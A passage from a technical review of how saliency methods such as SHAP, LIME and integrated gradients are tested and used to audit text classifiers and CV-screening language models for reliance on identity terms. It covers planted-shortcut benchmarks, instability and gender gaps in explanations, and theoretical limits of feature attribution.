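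GPT-3.5-Turbo, the language model used as the identifier, assigned 93 of the 400 words (23%) to a protected characteristic, including "headscarf", a proxy for religion. The count depends heavily on who labels the words. Two experts found 72 and 66 such words, and crowdworkers found 108. An existing dictionary of 51 identity terms would have identified only 9.

However, the 23% may include justified reliance, because the identifier only checks whether a word refers to a group. Racial slurs refer to groups, and a toxicity classifier may have good reason to react to them.

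Retraining reduced the count from 93 to 37 when the moderator deleted whole sentences and to 40 when it deleted single words. Replacing words worked less well, leaving a count of between 51 and 80. The classifiers trained after deletions had F1 scores at least as high as the original's. On employees' reviews of companies, a kind of text the classifier had not been trained on, deleting sentences cut the count from 76 to 16. In a classifier that recognised nurses from their biographies, deleting gender words reduced the number of gender words in the top 400 from 11 to 2.

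However, many of the words counted after deletion were new. Of the 37 in the Wikipedia test, only 16 were among the original 93. In a sentiment classifier for posts about an Indian election, deleting words did not change the count, which stayed at 16 of the top 200 negative words and 11 of the top 200 positive ones, although only four of the original words were still there. The retrained model may have turned to other identity terms, but a word can also move into the top 200 because others have dropped out, even if the model relies on it no more than before.

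Greco and colleagues also judged the retrained models with the same explainer and identifier that had selected the words to remove. If integrated gradients misses a word the classifier relies on, it can miss that word both before and after retraining. Swapping identity terms and counting how many predictions change would have been an independent check.

### Which false positives go with which scores

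Balkır and colleagues compared their scores with the classifiers' actual mistakes. They trained six classifiers using three datasets named after their first authors, Founta, Davidson and Vidgen. For each dataset, one classifier detected hate speech and the other detected abusive language in general. The table compares the sufficiency of "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful sentences with the share of harmless sentences about each group that the classifier flagged.

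| Classifier | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

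Across the twelve combinations of classifier and group, the correlation between sufficiency and false positives on harmless sentences is about 0.95. The correlation is about 0.76 for the average SHAP scores of the same words and about 0.62 for their average LIME scores. LIME did especially badly on the Davidson hate classifier, where "Muslims" had an average score just below zero even though the classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims.

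The close match for sufficiency is partly to be expected, because checking whether a classifier still flags an identity term when the words around it are harmless is almost the same as showing it harmless sentences about the group. The result also rests on only twelve data points covering two groups. It is more useful as a warning against reading a high SHAP or LIME score as a sign that the classifier will flag harmless mentions, as auditors often do.

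Low necessity was associated with a different kind of false positive, in which the classifier reacts to angry wording regardless of its target. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both terms (0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims") and flagged 37% of sentences that attacked objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged none of these sentences.

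This pattern is less consistent than the one for sufficiency. The two other abuse classifiers had almost identical necessity scores, but one flagged 14% of the attacks on objects and the other flagged none. The researchers also tested attacks on individuals and on groups such as artists, but flagging those is a mistake only for a hate speech classifier, because a general abuse classifier is supposed to flag them.

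### How thin the evidence was in 2022

In a review the same year, Balkır and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, for papers that cited an explanation method and mentioned fairness or bias. Many of the papers gave bias as a motivation, but only a handful used an explanation method to investigate it. All of these used saliency scores, and all but one applied them to just a few examples. For example, one paper used SHAP scores for two texts to illustrate the political bias of a hate speech model.

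Even after adding studies from outside the search, the reviewers listed only seven, almost all on hate speech. (The search covered a single archive, so it couldn't find *Bias in Bios*, which appeared at a conference on fairness.)

Explanations of a few texts are weak evidence because the auditor has to choose the texts. Balkır and colleagues point out that this choice requires deciding in advance which bias to look for, so unknown biases may go unnoticed. It is also hard to tell from one striking explanation how many other texts the problem affects.

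### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer audits are much larger. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. They could see only the services' outputs, which is enough to compute SHAP explanations. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to detect hate speech. They flagged too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including posts that argued against hate speech, and missed hateful posts that used coded language. The test texts were labeled, so Hartmann and colleagues could count these errors directly instead of inferring them from saliency.

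In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) studied CV screening using 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a fair score calculated by formula from qualifications. They trained scoring models based on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar text encoder, on a second set of scores that disadvantaged women. The models never received gender as an input, but they inferred it from the text. Women made up 30.6% of the BERT model's top 500 candidates, compared with 51.4% when it was trained on the fair scores.

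Peña and colleagues then used integrated gradients to find the 20 most relevant tokens in each CV and compared the most frequent ones for women and men. In education, these included "children", "husband" and "psychology" for women, and "technology" and "engineering" for men. After they masked the suspicious words and retrained the BERT model, women made up 49.2% of the top 500, and the model also found more of the best candidates. But they masked the applicants' names at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masking the words that saliency found.

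When an auditor can only query a commercial language model, SHAP by default needs 500 extra queries to explain one prediction, and LIME needs 5,000. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that avoids these queries by fitting a single formula to decisions the model has already made. The method scores each word by how much knowing that it is in the text helps predict the decision. The researchers applied it to a filter built on GPT-4.1-nano that selected CVs for IT jobs, and added the applicants' race, gender and political orientation to the formula. All three had negligible importance, which agreed with tests that changed names and political orientation in otherwise identical CVs.

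Such scores describe what predicts a decision, which may differ from what would change it. Like the version of SHAP that accounts for which words occur together, they can assign importance to a word that the filter ignores. The filter that Rawal and colleagues tested also had the fairly easy task of telling IT workers from teachers, bankers and accountants, so probably few decisions were close enough for a slight preference to change them.

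Whether changing sensitive attributes flips a decision depends heavily on how close the score is to the cut-off. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) used tabular census data to calculate what share of each decision's total attribution fell on sex, race and age. He then used that share to predict which decisions would flip if those features took the values of the advantaged group. The AUROC was 0.265, much worse than guessing. A candidate far below the cut-off can have a large share and still be rejected after the change, while a small share can be enough to flip a borderline case. Changing the features and measuring how far the score moved gave an AUROC of 0.963, but this is less impressive because the same change defines what counts as a flip. The data contained no text, but text classifiers also use cut-offs, so attribution shares may mislead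 there for the same reason.

Many of the 2026 audits of language models that screen CVs change the CV instead of using saliency. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models would call back Black and White applicants, using 24,024 pairs of CVs per model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting, even when told to ignore name and gender. Removing the name eliminated almost the whole advantage, which identifies the name as the main signal without token scores. Tan and colleagues found that asking models for their reasons didn't consistently reduce bias on their Singapore CVs and may have made it worse in some models.

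Saliency is still common for finding unknown cues, but how to interpret the results depends on what the classifier predicts. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used SHAP to find words that still revealed an applicant's gender after the obvious ones had been removed. The classifiers it explained were trained to predict gender, so the scores show which words reveal gender but not whether a model that assessed the applicants would use those words.

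### Why auditors use saliency, and what the law asks for

One reason to use saliency in an audit is that it doesn't require knowing who wrote each text. Auditors need that information to compare error rates between groups, but Balkır and colleagues note that it is often missing and that guessing it raises problems of privacy and consent. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *What's in a Name?*, add that using it may be illegal. Even auditors who have the information may not have enough data. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, found that standard fairness measures gave inconsistent results on small samples of biographies, and turned to explanations partly for that reason.

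Neither saliency nor swapping identity terms requires author labels. The stronger argument for saliency is that it can find words nobody thought to swap, like most of the 93 in the toxicity audit. An auditor can then swap or delete those words to see whether predictions change.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training data for possible biases, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article specifies a method, and producing saliency scores would not by itself satisfy either one.

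Regulators may also have limited access. Rawal and colleagues interpret Article 74 as letting regulators see a system's outputs on existing data but not necessarily submit new texts, which they would need to do to use SHAP, LIME or word swaps. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is more specific about measurement. According to Barach, it requires an annual audit that reports selection rates and impact ratios, which compare outcomes between groups.

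### When nobody knows the true answer

In most of these audits, nobody knew beforehand which words the classifier relied on. A low score for "women" may mean that the classifier ignores the word, or that another cue was enough to produce the same prediction. A high score may result from the method's choice of baseline or from how it replaces removed words. Agreement between two methods helps only a little, since SHAP and integrated gradients can make the same mistake.

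Such an audit also can't measure how much it missed. Greco and colleagues could count only the identity terms their method found. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models used in hiring, cautions that a lack of significant findings doesn't make a model neutral. Similarly, a list of top words with no identity terms on it doesn't show that a classifier is neutral.

*LIBERTy* (2026) includes a set of artificial personal statements for CV screening, generated from a causal diagram in which gender affects an applicant's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. The diagram specifies how gender is related to the ratings, but a classifier trained on the statements could still learn a shortcut that isn't in the diagram. To know what the classifier uses, researchers have to plant a cue in its training data and confirm that its predictions follow that cue.

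## Tests of whether saliency finds the words a model uses

Bastings and colleagues tested saliency methods by planting nonsense words that decided the label and checking whether each method ranked those words first. Other researchers have compared saliency scores with the words that people mark as evidence. But as Sarpong and Commey point out, people's choices alone can't establish what a model relies on.

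### How to plant a shortcut

A shortcut is a simple cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a good reason for it. Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds:

- *Single token*: one nonsense word sets the label by itself.
- *Token in context*: the nonsense word sets the label only if another special word is also in the text.
- *Ordered pair*: two nonsense words appear, and whichever comes first sets the label.

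Bastings and colleagues demonstrated the ordered pair with the nonsense words "zeroa" and "onea". The film review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labeled negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". "A charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original positive label because either nonsense word alone has no effect on the label. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of words. Some sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review that contains "3 out of 10", although "3" alone wouldn't indicate the sentiment.

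The researchers used three datasets: short film reviews of about 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. They took random texts from each dataset, inserted the nonsense words at random positions, set the labels to match the shortcut, and added the altered texts to the training data, which grew by 20%. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put single nonsense words into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a model had to learn the combination.

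The researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text token by token. To verify that the models used the shortcuts, they made test sets in which every text contained one. The models trained with shortcuts classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. On ordinary texts, the shortcut models lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, which means they had also learned the real task.

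Two numbers measure how well a saliency method does. *Precision at k* is the share of planted words among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the number of words in the shortcut:

precision at k = (planted words among the top k tokens) / k

*Mean rank* is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find all the planted words. If a method ranks "zeroa" first and "onea" tenth, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 10. A perfect method has a precision of 1, and its mean rank is 1 for a single word or 2 for a pair.

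### The best method depends on the model

The table gives the precision of each method on the toxicity data. The figures for integrated gradients are from the baseline that worked best for each model.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
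| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient, one of the simplest methods, had a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and its lowest precision was 0.87. On the LSTM, it mostly scored around 0.5, while gradient times input, which did badly on BERT, found all the single-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have direct connections that bypass some of the computation.

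A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. When the researchers averaged the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking the norm, the planted word in a toxic comment dropped from first place to 48th on average. They think this explains why another team, which used averages, had found planted words in short film reviews only 12–13% of the time. The precision of integrated gradients for a single word in the toxicity data ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, depending on the baseline and on whether the scores explained probabilities or logits. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made little difference. LIME's precision on the same task rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000.

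These results cast some doubt on the toxicity audit by Greco and colleagues, who used integrated gradients on a BERT classifier of Wikipedia comments. They averaged each word's scores over many texts, which may have canceled out some of the errors. But if integrated gradients can miss a word that determines the label, it can also miss an identity term that only shifts the prediction a little.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking whether a BERT classifier relies on simple combinations of words. But they trained each model only once, and their results show that a method's performance on one model poorly predicts its performance on another. An auditor could repeat the test on the classifier being audited by retraining a copy with a planted shortcut.

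### Testing with gendered words and actors' names

Nonsense words are unlike the words in a fairness audit, so *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used gendered words as the ones saliency should find. It took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and gave each a female, a male and a non-binary version. A classifier had to tell the versions apart. In one set of sentences, all the gendered words changed between versions, and in a harder set, only those referring to the subject did.

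For each sentence, the researchers calculated the share of total saliency that fell on the changed words. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT the researchers trained. But on the harder set, most methods gave the changed words less than a quarter of the total. A simple calculation of how strongly each word was associated with each label, which didn't use the model, beat every saliency method.

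That is compatible with the near-perfect scores in the planted-shortcut test because the two measures differ. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, and "she" scores 4 while every other token scores 1. "She" ranks first, so precision is 1, but it receives only 4/23, or 17%, of the total score.

The known answer in GECOBench also comes from the data, not from a check of the model. BERT learned gender stereotypes from the texts it was first trained on, so a classifier built on it may actually use words other than the gendered ones. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that when one of these other words is highlighted, a developer can't tell whether the cause is a biased model or some other artefact.

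Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, did check whether the model relied on the planted words. They used GPT-2, a small generative language model, and added actors' names to film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Planting names in about 72 of the 24,862 training reviews was enough to change the model's behaviour. Putting the actor from the negative reviews into positive ones cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the actor from the positive reviews into negative ones cut it from 70% to 33%. Even when only 80% of an actor's reviews had the matching label, accuracy still fell by 4 points in models trained with even fewer planted names.

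The researchers then compared the saliency of the planted name with that of a random name in the same place. LIME and their own method, head-based token attribution, both separated the two better than integrated gradients did. Head-based token attribution finds the attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights in each layer) whose output pushes the prediction towards one label, then scores each token by multiplying the attention it receives by the label information the head takes from it. Switching off these heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that much of the shortcut depended on them.

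Eshuijs and colleagues' method needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But they designed it after studying how GPT-2 handled these names, and they caution that it may fail on other cues. When a model processes a sentence properly, it may collect information from the sentence at the final full stop, and the method would then credit the full stop. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the language models that now screen CVs.

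### Stability and disagreement

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether classifiers that make the same predictions also have the same explanations, as one might expect. The researchers used four text encoders and four datasets, including the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. For each combination of encoder and dataset, they trained two classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the encoder. The two classifiers agreed on the vast majority of texts, and the researchers compared explanations only for those texts.

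They took the quarter of tokens with the highest scores under each model and calculated the overlap:

overlap = (tokens in both lists) / (tokens in at least one list)

If two lists of 12 tokens share 8, they contain 16 different tokens in total, so the overlap is 8/16, or 0.5. The average overlap was 0.68 for plain gradients, 0.65 for SHAP and 0.56 for integrated gradients. For BERT on the biographies, the overlap for integrated gradients was only 0.49.

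Zafar and colleagues also compared the words highlighted for each trained classifier with those highlighted for one whose top layers were still random. For plain gradients, the average overlap was 0.69, no lower than between two trained classifiers, so the gradients highlighted much the same words whether or not the top layers had learned the task. SHAP did much better, with an overlap of 0.29 between the trained and untrained classifiers, compared with 0.65 between two trained ones.

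Low overlap doesn't prove that the explanations are wrong. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy may be one cause. If several words in a biography point to "nurse", two classifiers can predict that label from different words. Two networks that give the same label can also compute different functions, so their gradients can differ.

Instability is still a problem for audits that compare a classifier before and after retraining. Greco and colleagues found new identity terms among the most influential words of their retrained toxicity classifier, but retraining on the original data with a different random start might also have introduced some of those terms. Retraining several times without deleting anything would show how much change to expect.

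Different methods also often disagree about the same model. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) describes agreement between methods as low overall. It cites a study of software defects in which methods disagreed most about which features were most important, less about their order and least about their sign. This is a problem for auditors because they mostly look at the top features.

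Two saliency methods can disagree without either being wrong, as when occlusion and SHAP disagree about the CV screener that rejects anyone whose CV contains "she" or "maternity". *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise attributes disagreement mainly to how methods measure effects, and less to differences in quality. Some researchers have nonetheless treated agreement with other methods as a sign of quality. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) examines this practice using five methods.

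The ranking of methods also changes with the test. Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens until the prediction changed. With BERT on the biographies, this meant removing 15% of the tokens using SHAP, 24% using integrated gradients, 28% using plain gradients and 51% in random order. Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients, the reverse of what Bastings and colleagues found. A good score on this test is weak evidence that a method has found what a classifier learned, because texts with many missing words are unlike anything in the training data and every method also beat random removal on the untrained classifiers. A high faithfulness score also doesn't predict how well a method detects biased predictions.

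### Explanations of texts about women and men

An audit that compares saliency between groups assumes that the explanations are equally good for both. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption for women and men with six saliency methods and five language models. It used the GECOBench sentences, as well as pairs of sentences that expressed or reversed a gender stereotype, and criminal records written as text, from which a model predicted reoffending.

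Four of their seven measures concern faithfulness. The two basic ones are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top words alone)

where f is the probability of the correct class. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words hurts the prediction, and a low value for sufficiency, because those words alone nearly preserve it. The "soft" versions of both blank out parts of each word's embedding according to its score instead of deleting whole words. The other three measures cover how concentrated the scores are and how much they change when the input changes slightly.

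Counting every combination of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, there were 5,040 comparisons. The difference between women and men was statistically significant in 72.4% of them. In 54.8% it was also at least 0.2 in size, measured by Cohen's d:

d = (mean for men − mean for women) / pooled standard deviation

A d of 0.2 is small. If scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a random text from the group with the higher average would score higher than one from the other group about 56% of the time. Some differences were much larger. For BERT on the GECOBench sentences in which all gendered words changed, the difference in comprehensiveness averaged 0.3 for integrated gradients and about 1.5 for LIME, though the LIME difference varied a lot between runs. Across methods, the share of comparisons with a significant difference of at least 0.2 ranged from 49% for integrated gradients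 to 60% for integrated gradients multiplied by the input. Which gender had the more faithful explanations depended more on the model than on the method.

Dhaini and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the balanced GECOBench sentences to rule out bias from earlier training. More than 80% of the comparisons still showed a significant difference, and the researchers concluded that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the difference.

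Comprehensiveness could also differ between women and men because of how the classifier works, even if the saliency scores describe it perfectly. Suppose a classifier labels a sentence female if it contains "she" and male otherwise. Removing "she" flips the prediction, while removing "he" changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is high for women and zero for men. This can easily happen when gender is the label, as in GECOBench. It is a less obvious explanation for the other two datasets, where comprehensiveness and sufficiency still differed significantly in 71.5% of runs on the stereotypes and 63% on the criminal records.

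*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that the soft measures compare methods unfairly, because methods with higher average scores keep more of the text during the test. Comparisons between groups could be unfair for the same reason if scores are higher on average in texts about women. The soft measures differed significantly between women and men in over 95% of runs on GECOBench but in fewer than 20% on the stereotypes.

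Dhaini and colleagues also suggest that larger models may have smaller gaps. But on the criminal records, their largest model had a true positive rate of 0 and a true negative rate of 1, so it apparently gave every record the same answer.

Despite these doubts, an auditor can't assume that saliency explanations are equally accurate for women and men. Suppose "she" and "he" affect a CV screener's predictions equally, but the saliency method picks up 90% of the effect of "she" and only 60% of the effect of "he". The average reliance score will be 50% higher for women, and the auditor will report unequal treatment where there is none. If "she" had the larger effect and the percentages were reversed, the method could hide real unequal treatment. Swapping the pronouns avoids both errors because it compares the predictions directly. An auditor who wants to use saliency could plant the same shortcut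 in texts about women and men and check that the method finds it equally often in both.

### Known and unknown cues

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photos of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

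They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. They counted a model as normal if this happened for less than 10%. They then compared saliency maps in three situations:

1. *Known cue*: does the map of a model that relies on the cue highlight it?
2. *Unknown cue*: on images without the cue, does the map of that model look different from a normal model's?
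3. *False alarm*: does the map of a normal model highlight the cue anyway?

If a model relied on the tag or the stripes, its saliency maps highlighted that cue in images that contained it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. When an image lacked the cue, the maps did not reliably show that the model relied on it.

The saliency maps often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't rely on it, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the model used it. Each map was compared with a perfect highlight of the tag, on a similarity scale where unrelated images score near 0. Using plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the normal model. On the dog photos, it was 0.71 and 0.76, respectively.

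In one study, 200 people, half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. When they saw saliency maps, they gave a classifier that relied on a planted cue a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible cues.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a model of relying on a visible cue to explain inputs that contain the cue, for the class it is thought to favour. For text, this means a saliency audit can only find cues that appear in the texts it explains. If a name appears in 0.3% of texts, as in the experiment with actors, a random sample of 200 texts is more likely than not to lack it.

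Later work is somewhat more hopeful about finding unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to reveal them. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur across many explanations. The researchers planted five cues in recordings, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The system correctly named three of those four, described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms.

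*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests which patterns a text classifier relies on without using saliency. A language model reads training texts and proposes patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains it. The researchers use statistical tests to keep the patterns associated with a label. Another language model then edits each pattern out of some texts while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction changes.

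The method was tested on classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Of ten patterns that predicted the label in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. On film reviews, the classifier relied on none of the patterns. So a pattern can be strongly associated with the label without the classifier using it. The method may also identify the wrong pattern as the one the classifier uses, because by default it removes several patterns from a text at once.

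### What planted words leave out

Bastings and colleagues inserted their nonsense words at random positions in random texts, so the words were unrelated to anything else in the texts. Signs of gender in a CV, however, tend to occur together. When any one of them is enough for a rejection, there is no single correct ranking of the words to check a saliency method against.

Identity terms are also common and have meanings of their own. "She" appears in the CVs of strong and weak candidates alike, and it is common in the text used to pretrain models. A screening model may lower its rating only slightly for "she", or only for some jobs, whereas the nonsense words decided the label every time. The actors' names are more realistic in this respect, but a name planted in 72 reviews is still a rare cue.

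The biggest difference is that planted words are never a legitimate reason for a prediction, whereas a good hate speech classifier should rely on "women" in "I hate women". *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models less dependent on shortcuts, treats the tokens with the highest integrated gradients scores as the shortcuts. That rule could wrongly mark "women" as a shortcut in this sentence.

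## Mathematical limits on what saliency scores can show

Tests with planted words show how well a saliency method works on a particular model, while mathematical results can cover all models of a certain kind. Several of these results show that even with a perfectly calculated score, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a classifier relies on a sensitive attribute.

### The impossibility theorem

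Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), studied whether a feature's score reveals how the model would respond to a small change in that feature. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. The first is *completeness*: the scores add up to f(x) − f₀, where f₀ is the prediction for the baseline in integrated gradients and the average prediction over a set of reference inputs in SHAP. The second property is *linearity*. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs:

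φᵢ(a·f + b·g) = a·φᵢ(f) + b·φᵢ(g)

Both properties sound harmless, and SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Completeness then fixes the score at f(x) − f₀, which depends on the model's output at x and on its reference value, but not on whether the output rises or falls around x. Suppose x follows a bell curve centred on 0, and compare two models at x = 1:

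f(x) = 2x

g(x) = 4x − 2x³

Both f and g equal 2 at x = 1 and average 0 over the bell curve, so SHAP gives x a score of 2 in each. Both also equal 0 at x = 0, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 2 as well. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 2.2 and g falls to about 1.74.

An auditor who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart. If she answers "the output rises" with probability p when the score is 2, she is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is, as they would if she ignored the score and tossed a coin. In this sense, the theorem shows that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing.

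The general proof works the same way. For any score and any behaviour close to x, one can change the model further away from x so that the reference value produces that score. With several features, one can add up such one-feature functions, and linearity gives the scores of the sum.

The construction assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near x and another way elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with many pieces can do this, and ordinary neural networks can represent them. The construction also assumes that at least some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of x, because it changes the function's behaviour only outside that neighbourhood.

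The theorem concerns features that can change by small amounts, which words can't, but a similar problem arises with the CV screeners that check for "she" and "maternity". When a CV contains both words, SHAP and integrated gradients give "she" a score of 0.5 whether the screener rejects CVs with either word or only those with both. Deleting "she" doesn't change the decision in the first case but reverses it in the second, so the effect of the deletion can't be determined from the scores alone.

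### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee fails in the worst case, but not necessarily for every model. Someone who knew that a screener simply added up points for words could tell from a word's SHAP score what effect deleting it would have. In some cases in the planted-word tests, integrated gradients also ranked the decisive word first almost every time. The theorem only rules out relying on the score alone when the model could be almost anything.

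An auditor who can run the model can test it directly, which is simpler than using saliency scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a concrete question, and show that repeatedly evaluating the model can then answer it better than many more complex attribution methods. For example, an auditor can check whether replacing "she" with "he" changes the decision on a CV by running the model on both versions. Broader questions take more runs, because the number of versions to try doubles with each additional word that might change. Saliency scores can still help the auditor choose which words to try.

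Another response is to give up completeness, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues is too restrictive. The paper keeps only linearity. Plain gradients are not complete either, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. For small enough changes, they give the right direction. In the example above, the gradient is 2 for f and −2 for g.

A result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) also limits what gradients can show. The paper starts with all the models that an auditor considers possible. Seeing the prediction for one input rules out some of them, and seeing the explanation rules out more. The paper calls an explanation *informative* only if it makes the remaining set less complex, where complexity means how well the models in the set could fit random labels.

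By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. The proof for gradients again uses a local change. We can change any model that agrees with the prediction in a tiny region around the input so that its gradient matches the one in the explanation. Its outputs at the other data points stay the same, so the auditor learns nothing about them from the gradient. Real models might have such small local fluctuations, and the gradient would then describe the fluctuation at the input.

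The standard is demanding, because a gradient that correctly gives the slope at one text still counts as uninformative. It suits audits, though, because auditors usually need to draw conclusions about texts other than the ones they explained.

Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients are informative for functions with small slopes and curvature, and that SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees. A developer could also attest that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input instead of at a single point. The researchers find it hard to imagine that current explanations of single predictions would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act without such assurances. They worked with tabular data, but an auditor of a large text classifier rarely has such assurances either.

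### Observational and interventional Shapley values

A separate dispute concerns correlated features. For the screener that uses only "maternity", SHAP gave "she" either 0.25 or 0, depending on how the screener's score is calculated when some words are missing. The 0.25 comes from the *observational*, or conditional, version, which takes correlations into account, and the 0 from the *interventional*, or marginal, version, which ignores them.

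In that example, half of all CVs contain both words and half contain neither. The table shows where the numbers come from by giving the model's expected output for a CV with both words when only some of those words are known.

| Known words | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "She" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Maternity" | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The observational and interventional versions differ only in the second row. In the observational version, every CV that contains "she" also contains "maternity", so the expected output rises to 1. The interventional version puts "she" into the CV but still samples whether "maternity" appears from all CVs, so the expected output stays at 0.5.

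A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. In the observational version, the first word added contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing, so each gets 0.25. In the interventional version, "she" contributes 0 and "maternity" contributes 0.5 in either order, so those are their Shapley values.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example, with the roles of the two features swapped, to argue for the interventional version. They distinguish a feature in the world from the value given to the program. Being a woman may be related to taking maternity leave, but the program's inputs can be set independently of each other, and only those inputs cause its output. The way to find out what an input does is therefore to set it and leave the others as they usually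 are. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional calculation, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, is the right definition.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe the choice as a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The observational version can reveal that a model works through a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders used neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race. But it requires a model of how all the features are related, and its scores depend on which features the auditor includes. In the example, "maternity" gets 0.5 if it is the only word the auditor scores, 0.25 if "she" is added, and 0.17 if "her" always appears as well. Each gendered word looks less important as the list grows, even though the screener hasn't changed.

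The interventional version avoids this but gives the model unrealistic inputs, such as a CV with "she" but without "maternity", a combination that never occurs in the example. The model didn't learn from such inputs, so its response to them may be weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

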